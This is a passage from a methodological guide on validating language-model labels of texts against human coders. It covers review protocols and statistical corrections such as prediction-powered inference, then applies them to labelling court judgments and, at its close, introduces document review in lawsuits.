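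The default rule for close cases therefore matters. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators judged what short texts in 11 languages revealed about the speaker, such as age or diet, without seeing the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection and some of the disagreements with the model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule limits the reviewer's drift towards the model's labels but leaves some human mistakes uncorrected.

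The log should keep the blind label, the machine label, the final label, the reviewer's name and the reason for any change. The researcher can then report the machine's accuracy against both the blind labels and the final labels. Suppose blind coders disagree with the machine on 60 of 400 texts, so its accuracy is 85%. If reviewers accept the machine's label for 30 of those texts in the second pass, the figure rises to 92.5%. If the study's conclusion depends on which figure is right, another expert can judge those 30 texts with both labels shown in random order and their sources hidden.

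*Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), also recommends logging overrides and the reasons for them. But a form that asks for a reason only when the reviewer changes a label makes approval easier, and workers in the emissions experiment rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more effort. Asking for a supporting passage whether the reviewer approves or changes the label removes that incentive but slows the work.

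### Planted errors, rotation and limits on volume

To test whether reviewers catch errors, a researcher can plant some by deliberately making labels wrong and mixing them in with the others. The ICO suggests a similar test, which it calls mystery shopping. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors (60%) and corrects 90 real errors in 1,000 labels. Dividing 90 by 0.6 suggests there were about 150 real errors, so about 60 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%, so between about 35 and 105 real errors could remain.

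This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of misspelt numbers but 31% of broken rules, so planting obvious mistakes would make a careless review look thorough. The best errors to plant are the machine's own mistakes from the blind check sample, shown to reviewers who have not seen those texts. Checking planted errors takes paid time, and too many of them may make reviewers change correct labels. The researcher also has to restore the right labels afterwards.

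Rotation means spreading the texts among reviewers so that no one person reviews all of one group's texts. Otherwise a sceptical reviewer might correct most of the errors in one party's statements while a trusting colleague leaves those in the other party's statements uncorrected, creating differential error. Random assignment prevents this, but it requires more people who know the whole codebook. None of the experiments above tested rotation, so the argument for it is based on the differences they found between reviewers.

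Limiting how many labels reviewers check each day gives them time to read. Someone who approves 2,000 labels in a seven-hour day averages less than 13 seconds on each, whereas the unaided workers in the New York experiment averaged 54 seconds on excerpts of about 100 words. But extra time doesn't guarantee better work. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more errors, after adjustment for their other characteristics, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

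### When assisted review is good enough

If most of the machine's suggestions are right, a reviewer who follows them will usually be right too, and may do better than a tired coder working without suggestions. For example, the reviewer might catch half of the machine's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct labels, while the unaided coder might be 90% accurate.

| Machine's accuracy | Accuracy after assisted review | Accuracy of the unaided coder |
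|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 85% | 91% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 90% |
| 98% | 97% | 90% |

At the assumed rates, assisted review is more accurate than unaided coding once the machine is right about 83% of the time. Above about 96%, the reviewer makes the labels worse by introducing more errors than they fix. Different rates would change these thresholds, and a project can estimate its own rates from its planted errors and blind sample.

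Most errors that remain after assisted review were made by the machine, so they may still differ between groups. Assisted review is acceptable for producing the final labels if a blind random sample from each group being compared shows that the reviewed labels are good enough. It works best when the text states the answer and the reviewers know the subject, as with the terrorism specialists.

A researcher can withhold suggestions for items the model handles badly. When a news report left out a fact, most of the models Gu and colleagues tested correctly answered "not available" only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they gave an answer that was not in the report. For items like these, reviewers should fill in a blank field.

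## Correcting results with the checked labels

If a check sample shows that the machine overstates a share by six percentage points, the researcher can subtract six points from the machine's figure instead of discarding the labels or publishing a figure they know is too high. The corrected figure depends partly on which texts people happened to check, but the researcher can calculate the resulting uncertainty.

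### Correcting a share

Count a "yes" label as 1 and a "no" label as 0. If the human labels are right, the true share of texts in a category is the machine's share plus the average of the human label minus the machine label across the whole collection. The researcher already has the machine's share. Only a full reading would give the exact average difference, but a random check sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. The corrected share is therefore

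$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(H_i - M_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the machine label of text $i$, $H_i$ is its human label, $N$ is the number of texts in the collection and $n$ is the number in the check sample $S$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea to medians and regressions. For a share, it is the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

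Suppose the machine marks 27% of 10,000 texts as attacks on an opponent. People check a random 500 and find 40 false positives and 10 missed attacks. The human label minus the machine label is −1 for each false positive, +1 for each missed attack and 0 for the other 450 texts, so the average difference is −30/500, or −6 percentage points. Adding this to the machine's 27% gives a corrected share of 21%.

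The standard error combines the uncertainty from the two averages:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(H-M)}{n}+\frac{\text{Var}(M)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0964}{500}+\frac{0.1971}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0146$$

The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The formula treats the two averages as independent, which is approximately true when the check sample is a small part of the collection. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of about 1.8 points, and a researcher would need about 780 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

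In this example, the human labels alone also give a share of 21%, because the machine marked 27% of the sample, the same share as in the whole collection. Usually these two machine shares differ slightly. If the machine had marked 30% of the checked texts, the sample would probably contain a higher share of attacks than the collection, so the formula would lower the human figure by three percentage points. This adjustment makes the estimate more precise even though many of the machine labels are wrong.

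### Allowing for unequal sampling

The basic formula assumes that every text had the same chance of being checked. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a version for samples in which the chances differ, which they call design-based supervised learning. It gives every text a corrected label:

$$\tilde H_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(H_i - g_i)$$

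Here $R_i$ is 1 if people checked the text and 0 if they did not, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text was selected for checking, and $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label. In the simplest case, $g_i$ is the machine label, and an unchecked text keeps that label.

Each text in the example had a 5% chance of selection, so every error that people found counts 20 times. A false positive gets a corrected label of 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19, and a missed attack gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0), or 20. These labels are meaningless for a single text, but their sum gives the corrected total. The 40 false positives each lower the original count of 2,700 by 20, and the 10 missed attacks each raise it by 20. The corrected total is therefore 2,700 − (40 × 20) + (10 × 20) = 2,100, or 21% of the collection. The method does not show which of the unread labels are wrong.

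The weights matter more in a stratified sample. In the earlier example of 20,000 campaign statements, the machine marked 1,000 as attacks. People checked 200 of those, each with a weight of 5, and found 40 false positives. They also checked 200 of the rest, each with a weight of 95, and found two missed attacks. The corrected total is 1,000 − 200 + 190, or 990 attacks, which is just under 5% of the statements. A researcher who ignored the weights would subtract (40 − 2)/400, or 9.5 percentage points, from the machine's share of 5% and get a negative share.

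Egami and colleagues usually replace the machine label with a better prediction of the human label. They train a small statistical model on the checked texts to predict the human label from the machine label and other known facts, such as the source or date. To keep the model from predicting labels it was trained on, they split the collection into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. Poor predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it in large samples, provided the researcher knows each text's probability of being selected for checking and none of these probabilities is zero.

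### Why a poor machine does not help

The correction subtracts the machine's bias, but the machine's errors also add noise. The table varies the number of errors in the 500 checked texts while keeping the machine's share at 27% and the true share at 21%. The standard error from the human labels alone is always 1.8 points.

| Machine's accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, tuned correction |
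|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 30 | 0 | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 90% | 40 | 10 | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 84% | 55 | 25 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 76% | 75 | 45 | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |

At 84% accuracy the full correction gains nothing, and at 76% the researcher would do better to ignore the machine. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the general condition. When people check only a small part of the collection, the full correction beats human labels alone if

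$$\text{Cov}(H, M) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(M)$$

In other words, the machine labels have to follow the human ones closely enough to make up for the variation they add.

The tuned correction in the last column comes from *PPI++* (2023), which adds a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how much the machine labels count:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} H_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} M_i\right)$$

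At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ it applies the full correction. The researcher calculates the best value of $\lambda$ from the check sample. In the table, the best value falls from 0.74 in the top row to 0.31 in the bottom row. According to *PPI++*, tuning is "essentially never worse" than either extreme, although a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the best $\lambda$.

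Egami and colleagues found in real data that the gain over using human labels alone was smaller when the model was less accurate. They estimated how common various categories were, using 100 human labels and flan-ul2, an open-weight model that is now very old. For misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, design-based supervised learning reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 4.3. For language expressing power, where the model was 61% accurate, it reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9. Using the model's labels without correction gave typical errors of 9.2 points for misinformation and 26.6 for language expressing power.

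### Checking the doubtful texts more often

Targeted review can be used to correct results if every text still has a known chance of being selected. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, confidence-driven inference. The model labels every text and states its confidence. People label a first batch, and a program uses these labels to estimate how the stated confidence relates to actual errors. Texts with a higher predicted error then get a higher chance of selection, and the program updates its predictions as more human labels arrive. The final estimate weights each checked text using its selection probability, with $\lambda$ tuned to set how much the estimate relies on the model's labels.

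The three methods share the same core, a machine-based estimate plus a weighted average of human-minus-machine differences.

| Method | Which texts people check | What the human labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | A simple random sample, in the basic version | The machine label |
| Design-based supervised learning | Any sample with known, non-zero probabilities | A prediction based on the machine label and other facts |
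| Confidence-driven inference | Doubtful texts more often, with known probabilities | The machine label, multiplied by a tuned $\lambda$ |

Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on five estimates concerning politeness, news headlines about global warming, and political bias, with labels from GPT-4o. With 500 human labels, the method produced estimates as precise as those from 650 human labels alone in the worst case and about 2,100 in the best. A version with random sampling and no tuning did worse than human labels alone on both politeness estimates.

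For the headlines, they estimated whether words such as "expert" and "proven" were more common in headlines that treated global warming as a serious concern. The estimates from GPT-4o's labels alone were in the wrong direction, and their confidence intervals never contained the estimate from the full set of human labels. Yet GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels more closely on this task than on politeness or bias.

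### Correcting a comparison or a regression

To compare two groups, a researcher can correct each group's share separately. In the earlier example of a reversed finding, the machine measured 27.5% in group A and 29.4% in group B. On average, a check would show that it understated A by 2.5 points and overstated B by 9.4, and correcting for these errors would give the true shares of 30% and 20%. A single correction for the whole collection would move both shares by the same amount and leave the gap reversed.

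For a regression, the researcher replaces each machine label with its corrected label and estimates the regression in the usual way. A logistic regression normally picks coefficients that leave the prediction errors unrelated to the explanatory variables. With corrected labels, the coefficients $\beta$ solve

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i\left(\tilde H_i - \frac{1}{1+e^{-X_i^\top \beta}}\right) = 0$$

where $X_i$ contains the explanatory variables for text $i$, such as the author's party and the year, and the fraction is the predicted probability of a "yes". Many standard programs for logistic regression reject an outcome of −19, so the researcher may need software written for the method.

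In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only about 40% of the time. They also tested their correction method on real data, predicting whether a bill in Congress concerned the economy from a legislator's chamber, party and ideology. Both their method and human labels alone gave intervals with the right coverage. With GPT-3's labels, which were 68% accurate, their method's typical error was 14% smaller than that of human labels alone. Giving GPT-3 five examples first improved its labels and increased the difference to 31%.

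This version of the method handles text labels as the outcome of a regression, not as an explanatory variable. It also needs the whole collection of texts before sampling starts, so a check sample drawn this year can't correct the labels on next year's texts.

Tuning the prompt on the check sample also makes the correction too small and the margin of error too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and found that it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow in data on house prices. They also warn that no method gives an unbiased answer if labels are missing for a reason related to the answer itself. This could happen if coders skip the texts they find hardest, and using the human labels alone would then give a biased answer too.

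### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested how well human labels prevent wrong conclusions. They chose texts for human labelling in three ways: at random, by low model confidence, or by predicted error. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with machine labels, or mixed them and applied a correction. In both mixed approaches, the machine labels came from a random model, GPT-4o, or the model that did best on the human-labelled texts, which made 21 combinations in total.

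Analyses that used only 100 human labels gave false positives for about 10% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Mixing human and machine labels without correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it greatly. But the corrected analyses missed real effects more often than uncorrected mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points.

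Uncorrected mixing fails because it replaces only the labels that people checked. In the example of 10,000 texts, replacing 500 machine labels with human ones would lower the estimated share from 27% to 26.7%, but the true share is 21%. The other 9,500 labels remain as biased as before, and having so many of them makes the margin of error look small.

The corrections miss real effects because 100 human labels contain little information, so a correct margin of error has to be wide. The table shows how often each approach would find a significant difference in the right direction for the same two groups, with a true gap of 10 points and 10,000 machine labels in each group.

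| Texts checked in each group | Human labels alone | Full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 35% |
| 200 | 64% | 87% |
| 500 | 96% | Over 99% |

Uncorrected mixing would usually find a significant difference with only 50 checked texts per group, but in the wrong direction. In other studies, the machine's bias happens to match the direction of a real effect, and the researcher gets credit for finding it even though the labels don't establish it. Some of the effects that corrections "miss" are of this kind. Baumann and colleagues describe the result as an inherent statistical trade-off, not a failure of the methods.

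Human labels alone did better overall than the corrections. With 1,000 human labels, the risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels. In theory, a tuned correction should at least match human labels alone, but the theory describes large samples, which may partly explain the difference. The human sample could also make up as much as 70% of a dataset in these tests, which leaves little for machine labels to add. They can add more when a researcher has, for example, 500 human labels and a million texts.

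Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result a few months earlier in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. Using four datasets and four sources of machine labels, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they measured how close each estimate came to the estimate from a fully human-labelled dataset, not whether it was significant. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning came closer than human labels alone. The design-based method usually did best, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. They started at 200 human labels because the corrections were unstable below that.

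Together, the two tests suggest checking at least 200 texts, and more when comparing groups, then reporting the corrected estimate beside the one from human labels alone. The researcher should decide in advance which estimate is the main result, so that they can't pick the more convenient one. If the two estimates differ by much more than their margins of error allow, the weights or the sampling record may contain a mistake.

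Baumann and colleagues suggest uncorrected mixing for studies where missing a real effect is the greater worry, such as replications. But with a false-positive rate of 30% or more, a significant result from such a study is weak evidence that the effect is real. Checking more texts reduces missed effects without raising the false-positive rate.

### When the human labels are uncertain too

All these methods move the estimate towards what the human coders would have found if they had read everything. If the coders consistently overlook sarcastic attacks, the corrected share will exclude those attacks too.

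Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with a common case in which coders label the whole check sample but an expert settles only some of those labels. Their method applies the correction twice. The expert's decisions first correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the machine's. In symbols, each text in the check sample gets

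$$\hat H_i = m_i + \frac{V_i}{\rho_i}\,(A_i - m_i)$$

where $m_i$ predicts the expert's label from the coders' labels, the machine label and other known facts, $A_i$ is the expert's label, $V_i$ is 1 if the expert reviewed the text and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_i$ is the chance of that review. The result takes the place of $H_i$ in design-based supervised learning.

They tested this on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. When the coders' labels carried useful information, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone. The confidence intervals kept their intended coverage.

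The method changes which texts a project should send to its expert. Many teams send only the texts on which coders disagree, so the other texts have no chance of review. The researcher then can't estimate how often both coders made the same mistake. Reviewing most disagreements and a random tenth of the agreements would avoid this. The method still treats the expert's label as the right answer, so it can't correct the expert's misreading of the construct.

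### Bounds for texts with no single right label

Some texts have two defensible labels even after experts have discussed them. A correction that requires one right answer for each text will then be too precise. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the range of results that the defensible labels allow. For a share, the lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a "no" and the upper bound counts every one as a "yes":

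$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-A_i)M_i \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-A_i)M_i + A_i\right]$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 otherwise. If 200 of 1,000 statements are clearly attacks, 740 clearly are not and 60 are ambiguous, the share of attacks lies between 20% and 26%. This version assumes that the labels on the clear texts are right. A fuller version corrects those labels too.

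Researchers can estimate the share of ambiguous texts without reading the whole collection. They can use disagreement among several models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample, just as they would correct a machine label. Suppose the models disagree on 8% of 10,000 texts. Reviewers read a random 500 and find 25 ambiguous texts on which the models agreed and 15 clear texts on which they disagreed. The net difference is 10 in 500, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated share of ambiguous texts rises to 10%, and the bounds are 10 points apart. Each bound has its own margin of error because it depends on the sample.

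Reviewers who mark too many texts as ambiguous make the bounds wider than necessary. Nakamura and colleagues consider it worse to mark too few, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The bounds on a comparison between groups come from the least and most favourable labels for each group. Suppose 30% of party A's statements and 20% of party B's are clearly attacks.

| Ambiguous share in each party | Party A's range | Party B's range | Possible gap, A minus B |
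|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30% to 34% | 20% to 24% | 6 to 14 points |
| 12% | 30% to 42% | 20% to 32% | −2 to 22 points |

If 4% of the texts are ambiguous, party A attacks more often no matter how those texts are labelled, but at 12% the bounds no longer show which party attacks more.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same thing when they returned to the United Nations speeches on climate change. The original study asked whether permanent members of the Security Council and small island states differed from other countries in presenting climate change as a security threat. The three researchers reviewed a random 200 of about 4,500 passages and judged 24 (12%) ambiguous. The bounds were wide enough for an estimated difference to change direction. Design-based supervised learning and uncorrected machine labels both gave much narrower ranges because they gave each passage a single label.

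The bounds describe an extreme case, so they don't show that the original finding was wrong. The gap between the two parties would reverse only if a coder labeled nearly all of party A's ambiguous statements "no" and nearly all of party B's "yes". If one rule settled every ambiguous statement the same way, the gap would stay at 10 points. A consistent rule might still reverse the gap if the two parties' statements are ambiguous for different reasons. Researchers can report the results under each plausible rule beside the full bounds to help readers judge whether a reversal would require inconsistent coding.

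Nakamura and colleagues object that averaging the coders' competing labels into a single figure creates a new quantity, which depends on how much weight each reading gets. If two of three coders prefer the broad definition of an attack, the average mostly reflects that definition, even though nobody has argued that it is better.

The bounds are too wide to use when they include results that would lead to opposite conclusions. In a comparison of two groups, this happens once the ambiguous share in the lower group reaches the gap between the clear shares, which is 10 points in the example. Checking more texts won't narrow the bounds, because their width comes from the disputed definition, not from sampling. The researcher has to go back to the codebook or report that the question can't be answered from these texts.

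## Labelling court decisions and other legal texts for scholarship

Legal scholars turned judgments into data by hand long before they had language models. *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age* (Chau and Livermore, 2024) describes how research assistants read each document and sorted it under a fixed scheme, which was slow, expensive and sometimes unreliable. Labels can record who won, the *legal factors* in a case (the facts courts weigh when they apply a rule), or the kind of reasoning a judge used. Scholars also label clauses in contracts and privacy policies, for example to find out which companies say they sell customers' data.

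Most of a judgment may be irrelevant to the label. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025), law students read 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts and found none of the eight kinds of argument they were looking for in 87% of the paragraphs. A single sentence can decide a case, for example when one reference to a legal principle outweighs many citations of statutory text. Judges also set out arguments they later reject, which a model can mistake for the court's own view.

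Words can also have a special meaning in law. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable under import tariff law. To a legal theorist, "formal" reasoning means deciding by rules and their wording, whatever the consequences, not using polite or official language. Even lawyers who know the terms often disagree about how to apply them.

### When the judgment states the answer

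The easiest labels record something the court had to state, such as who won. Zambrano (2024), in *Case Law as Data*, labelled 100 French appeal decisions by hand for each of four kinds of dispute and compared the labels with those of two open-weight models. Llama 3 made about one error per 100 documents when the questions were specific to each kind of dispute. Vaguer requests for the "case outcome" often gave inconsistent results.

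This is a strong result, but in several types of case one outcome was far more common than the others. Judges extended psychiatric detention in 90 of the 100 cases of that type, so a program that always answered "extended" would have been 90% accurate. Even if Llama 3 labelled all ten releases correctly, its true error rate on releases could be as high as 26%. Zambrano was the only human annotator. He gave the models only the first and last 2,000 characters of each decision, which worked for outcomes because French judgments put the ruling at the end, but shortening the text this way would remove most of the court's reasoning.

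Some facts that look easy to find need interpretation. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) extracted details of drink- and drug-driving offences from 200 Slovak judgments. Two law students labelled each description independently, and a third person, who never saw the model's output, settled their disagreements. The table shows agreement under the revised instructions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

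| Fact | Between the two students | Between two runs of the model | Between the model and the settled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance used | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Type of vehicle | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Status of driving licence | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Reason for the police check | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The last two facts were difficult for different reasons. Many judgments don't mention a licence, so the instructions have to specify whether silence means the driver had a valid one. For the police check, the students disagreed about whether erratic driving pointed to suspected intoxication or a traffic violation. On both facts, the model's labels agreed much more closely with each other across runs than with the settled labels, so rerunning it would not have revealed the problem.

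Results were better with clearer instructions. After Knap and colleagues revised the definitions and categories, the share of correct values rose from 52% to 70%, and from 40% to 92% for the substance used. The reference labels changed along with the instructions, so some of the gain may have come from labels that were easier to match. For a second offence, driving while banned, closed questions with fixed answer formats gave a kappa above 0.9 against the settled labels for seven of eleven facts, but only 0.08 for additional traffic violations. The students had trouble with these violations too, and in 18 of their 21 disagreements one student had recorded a violation that the other left out. A second reader is therefore useful even for plain facts, which a single reader can miss.

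Legal factors can be partly factual and partly interpretive. In the talk *Large Language Models and Empirical Legal Studies*, Savelka (2026) described work on 211 American cases about police searches of stopped vehicles for drugs. Judges in these cases consider factors such as a rented car, odd travel plans or a strong air freshener. A checker can easily see whether an opinion mentions a rented car, but needs legal judgement to decide whether the judge relied on it.

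Savelka and two colleagues also had GPT-4 propose categories for descriptions of thefts in Czech court opinions. Its first attempts were reasonable and improved after a legal expert commented on them in ordinary language. For the vehicle searches, Knap and colleagues report that factors proposed by a model helped predict outcomes, but less well than factors defined by experts. Savelka considers expert supervision important and leaves open how to validate a pipeline in which AI does everything. Once the categories exist, lawyers can write them into a codebook and check the labels in the usual way. That check would not reveal a useful category that the model never proposed, so an expert also needs to read some cases without seeing the model's list.

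### When lawyers have to interpret

Two early studies of US Supreme Court opinions reached opposite conclusions about GPT-4 because they set it different tasks. In *How to Use Large Language Models for Empirical Legal Research*, Choi (2024) tested whether it could identify the court's use of a particular canon, a conventional rule for interpreting statutes. Choi found that GPT-4 did this simple classification task about as well as law-student coders and significantly better than older software. Extra training and specialised prompts brought no improvement.

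*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that lawyers find hard. Four senior law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs as "formal", "grand" or neither. Formal reasoning applies a rule as part of a closed system, while grand reasoning also considers whether the result makes sense socially, politically and economically. The students revised their codebook every week for a semester. Their agreement improved after they received a decision chart that broke the choice into smaller questions, but Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.63.

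GPT-4 received the same definitions as the students but applied the label "formal" to about three and a half times as many paragraphs. Its F1 scores were 0.36 for formal, 0.44 for grand and 0.58 for neither. These average 0.46, although Thalken and colleagues report an overall average of 0.22. LEGAL-BERT, a small model trained on legal texts and then on the students' labels, averaged 0.70, but scored only 0.55 for formal reasoning. The researchers did not try to find the best prompt for GPT-4.

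Current models do much better on a related task. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three law-trained annotators 14 questions about each of 220 Supreme Court opinions, including whether the opinion favoured strict rules or practical consequences. The annotators' overall kappa was 0.47, and leading models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The question about rules and consequences was among the five on which the annotators agreed most. Their agreement on those five was 76% to 81%, and the models' average agreement with them was 75% to 79%.

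This doesn't mean that a model can replace the lawyers on every collection. The annotators read each majority opinion alongside the dissent, which makes the contrast between them clearer than in an isolated paragraph. The models also seemed to have memorized many of the cases. Given only the facts and the legal question, they chose the Court's answer 91% of the time. A model may also have been trained on commentary about a famous opinion, so its score on such cases may overstate its accuracy on obscure judgments from lower courts.

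Better instructions don't always settle disagreements between lawyers. The law students working with Koref and colleagues reached an agreement score (alpha) of about 0.95 when labelling arguments based on earlier cases, but only about 0.20 for arguments about practical consequences. More examples, better definitions and flowcharts only modestly improved agreement in the weakest categories. Most of the disagreements were reasonable, and the researchers concluded that the concepts were too imprecise for real decisions.

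Scholars have often described Czech courts as preoccupied with the wording of statutes, but only 5.7% of the arguments in the study's sample were based on wording, compared with 37.4% based on earlier cases. The figure for wording may well be right, but it is much less certain than the figure for earlier cases. Agreement between the students was excellent for arguments from earlier cases, but for arguments from wording, alpha was 0.54 in one part of the data and 0.28 in the other. A senior arbiter settled disagreements by choosing between the students' labels, so this step could not restore an argument that both students had missed.

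### Matching the check to the label

These differences call for different checks.

| | Answer stated in the text, such as who won | Answer that needs interpretation, such as whether the court reasoned formally |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Law students who have practised with the codebook | Lawyers who know the concept and have practised with the codebook |
| Number for each text | Two | Three, plus a senior arbiter |
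| Disagreement | Usually a mistake or a missing rule: reread the text and correct it | Possibly two defensible readings: keep every label and test the conclusion under each |

People with law degrees still need training before they label legal texts. For *HKJudge* (2026), a collection of labelled Hong Kong judgments, researchers trained ten graduate students in legal linguistics until each exceeded 80% accuracy on texts with known labels, and only then accepted their work. That threshold suits categories with agreed answers, but when categories are contested, people could pass by copying the views of whoever wrote the answer key.

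When the output is a sentence, such as the principle for which a case is cited, two differently worded answers may both be right. For *SG-LegalCite* (2026), three legal experts therefore rated the extracted principles on a five-point scale instead of looking for an exact match. They compared two models on 15 Singapore judgments without knowing which model had produced which answers.

Existing expert labels can save work, but only for the categories they cover. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, looked for privacy policies that disclose a practice clearly only in a section for residents of one place, such as California. The audit of 123 large companies found 282 possible instances at 77 of them. Of these, 138 instances at 54 companies involved practices validated against OPP-115, a set of 115 policies labelled by law students. OPP-115 dates from 2016, and the newer categories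 central to the argument still lacked independent validation. Brackin reports both totals and presents the work as a source of hypotheses, which is the right way to handle partly checked labels.

### Labels and legal meaning

Some judges have used models to help decide what legal words mean. In 2024 the American judge Kevin Newsom proposed this in an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object that the judge still has to choose the prompt and the relevant context, while the model's developers make further choices that the judge can't see. They also argue that "ordinary meaning" is what a reasonable reader would understand, which depends partly on values, so there is no fact to score the model against. They add that even a perfect prediction of public opinion would lack the authority to decide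 a case.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls the experimental results supporting such uses brittle and often arbitrary. But *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports that leading models predicted how people would read disputed texts about as well as judges did in real cases, but no better. Accurate predictions would not resolve the objection about authority.

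A scholar who labels opinions under a codebook makes a more limited claim. The codebook defines the category, lawyers can apply it to the same opinions to measure the machine's errors, and the label doesn't decide anyone's case. The objection still applies to the choice of categories. Koref and colleagues counted arguments from a law's drafting history as non-formalistic, while noting that German lawyers might see them as formalistic. Checking a sample of labels can't settle that choice, so the scholar has to defend it. The same is true of a label such as "the court read the statute unreasonably", which requires the model to give a legal opinion.

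### A protocol for coding several thousand judgments

Suppose a scholar wants to know whether the reasoning of two appeal courts became less formalistic after 2014. The collection contains 6,000 judgments, 1,500 from each court in each period. Each judgment needs two labels, one for who won and one for whether the reasoning was formalistic.

1. Compare the collection with the courts' own records to see what is missing. Knap and colleagues had administrative data on 126,795 judgments and found that the availability of full texts varied by court. If a court began publishing more of its routine dismissals in 2014, its reasoning could appear to change when only its publishing policy had.

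2. Write the codebook and pilot it on other judgments, as described earlier. It should include a decision chart and a rule for arguments that the court reports but rejects.

3. Give the model the full text and require a quoted passage for every label, along with who is speaking: the court, a party or a lower court. A program then confirms that the passage appears word for word in the judgment. The passage may not be the one that decided the case, and a finding that something is absent has no passage to quote, so the quotations don't replace the next step.

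4. Draw 100 judgments at random from each court in each period. Two trained reviewers record who won, and three lawyers independently label the reasoning. Everyone works blind from the full judgments, and a senior lawyer settles disagreements and gives reasons.

5. Calculate the machine's errors separately for each court and period, and correct the results.

The blind check takes a lot of work. The Czech project needed more than 1,000 hours, including training, for about 450 decisions. At that pace, 400 judgments would take about 900 hours, and all 6,000 would take more than 13,000. Assigning one overall label takes less time than marking eight kinds of argument paragraph by paragraph, although a third reader adds some time.

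The table shows what the check might find for the two courts combined.

| Period | Machine's formalistic share | Wrongly labelled formalistic, of 200 checked | Formalistic but missed, of 200 checked | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 60% | 24 | 8 | 52% |
| From 2014 | 45% | 14 | 12 | 44% |

The apparent fall of 15 points shrinks to 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The scholar can report that formalistic reasoning probably became less common, but not that the change was large. If many judgments have two defensible labels, the scholar should also report the bounds described earlier.

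Lawyers should then read in full every case on which the argument rests. These include the judgments that the article quotes or discusses, any decision said to have changed the courts' approach, and apparent exceptions to the trend. A leading case is only one of 6,000 judgments, but a mistake about it could undermine the article's explanation even if the percentages are right. The lawyers should also look for later appeals and contrary passages. If they find wrong labels, the scholar should correct them in the published dataset but calculate the corrected shares from the original machine labels, so that no error is corrected twice.

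## Document review in lawsuits

In American civil lawsuits, each party can request documents from the other during a stage called discovery. The party that receives a request searches its own files for the documents that fall within it, which lawyers call *responsive* or, more loosely, relevant. It holds back any that are privileged, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, and hands over the rest. The other side usually can't inspect the documents labeled irrelevant, so a single wrong label can stop it from ever seeing a document. A legal scholar who mislabels a few judgments, by contrast, can correct for the errors and publish a margin of error.

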